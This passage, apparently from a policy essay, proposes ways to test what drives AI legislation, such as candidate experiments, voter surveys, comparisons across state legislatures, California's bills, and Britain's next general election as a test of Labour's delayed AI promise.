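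To settle the question, researchers could show people pairs of invented candidates whose party, record and position on AI vary at random, and measure how much the AI position changes people's choices. This method exaggerates the effect because it draws voters' attention to the issue, so a tiny effect would be strong evidence for the rival explanation. Researchers could also survey the same voters before and after a campaign, and compare districts where the candidates differed on AI with similar districts where they did not.

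Evidence about legislators would be at least as useful. If public opinion drives policy, states where people are more worried about AI should pass stronger laws than equally lobbied states where people are less worried. If incidents drive it, legislatures should act soon after a serious failure, whatever local people thought beforehand. If company support drives it, laws should pass in the form the largest developers will accept. California's two bills fit this last prediction best so far, but two bills are a small sample, and Newsom may have had other reasons for his decisions.

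Britain will have its own test at its next general election, due by August 2029. Labour has so far broken a clear promise that most people supported. If hardly any of the voters it loses mention AI, its ministers will have been right to think the delay would lose few votes. A serious AI accident before the election would spoil the test, since many more people might then vote on AI.
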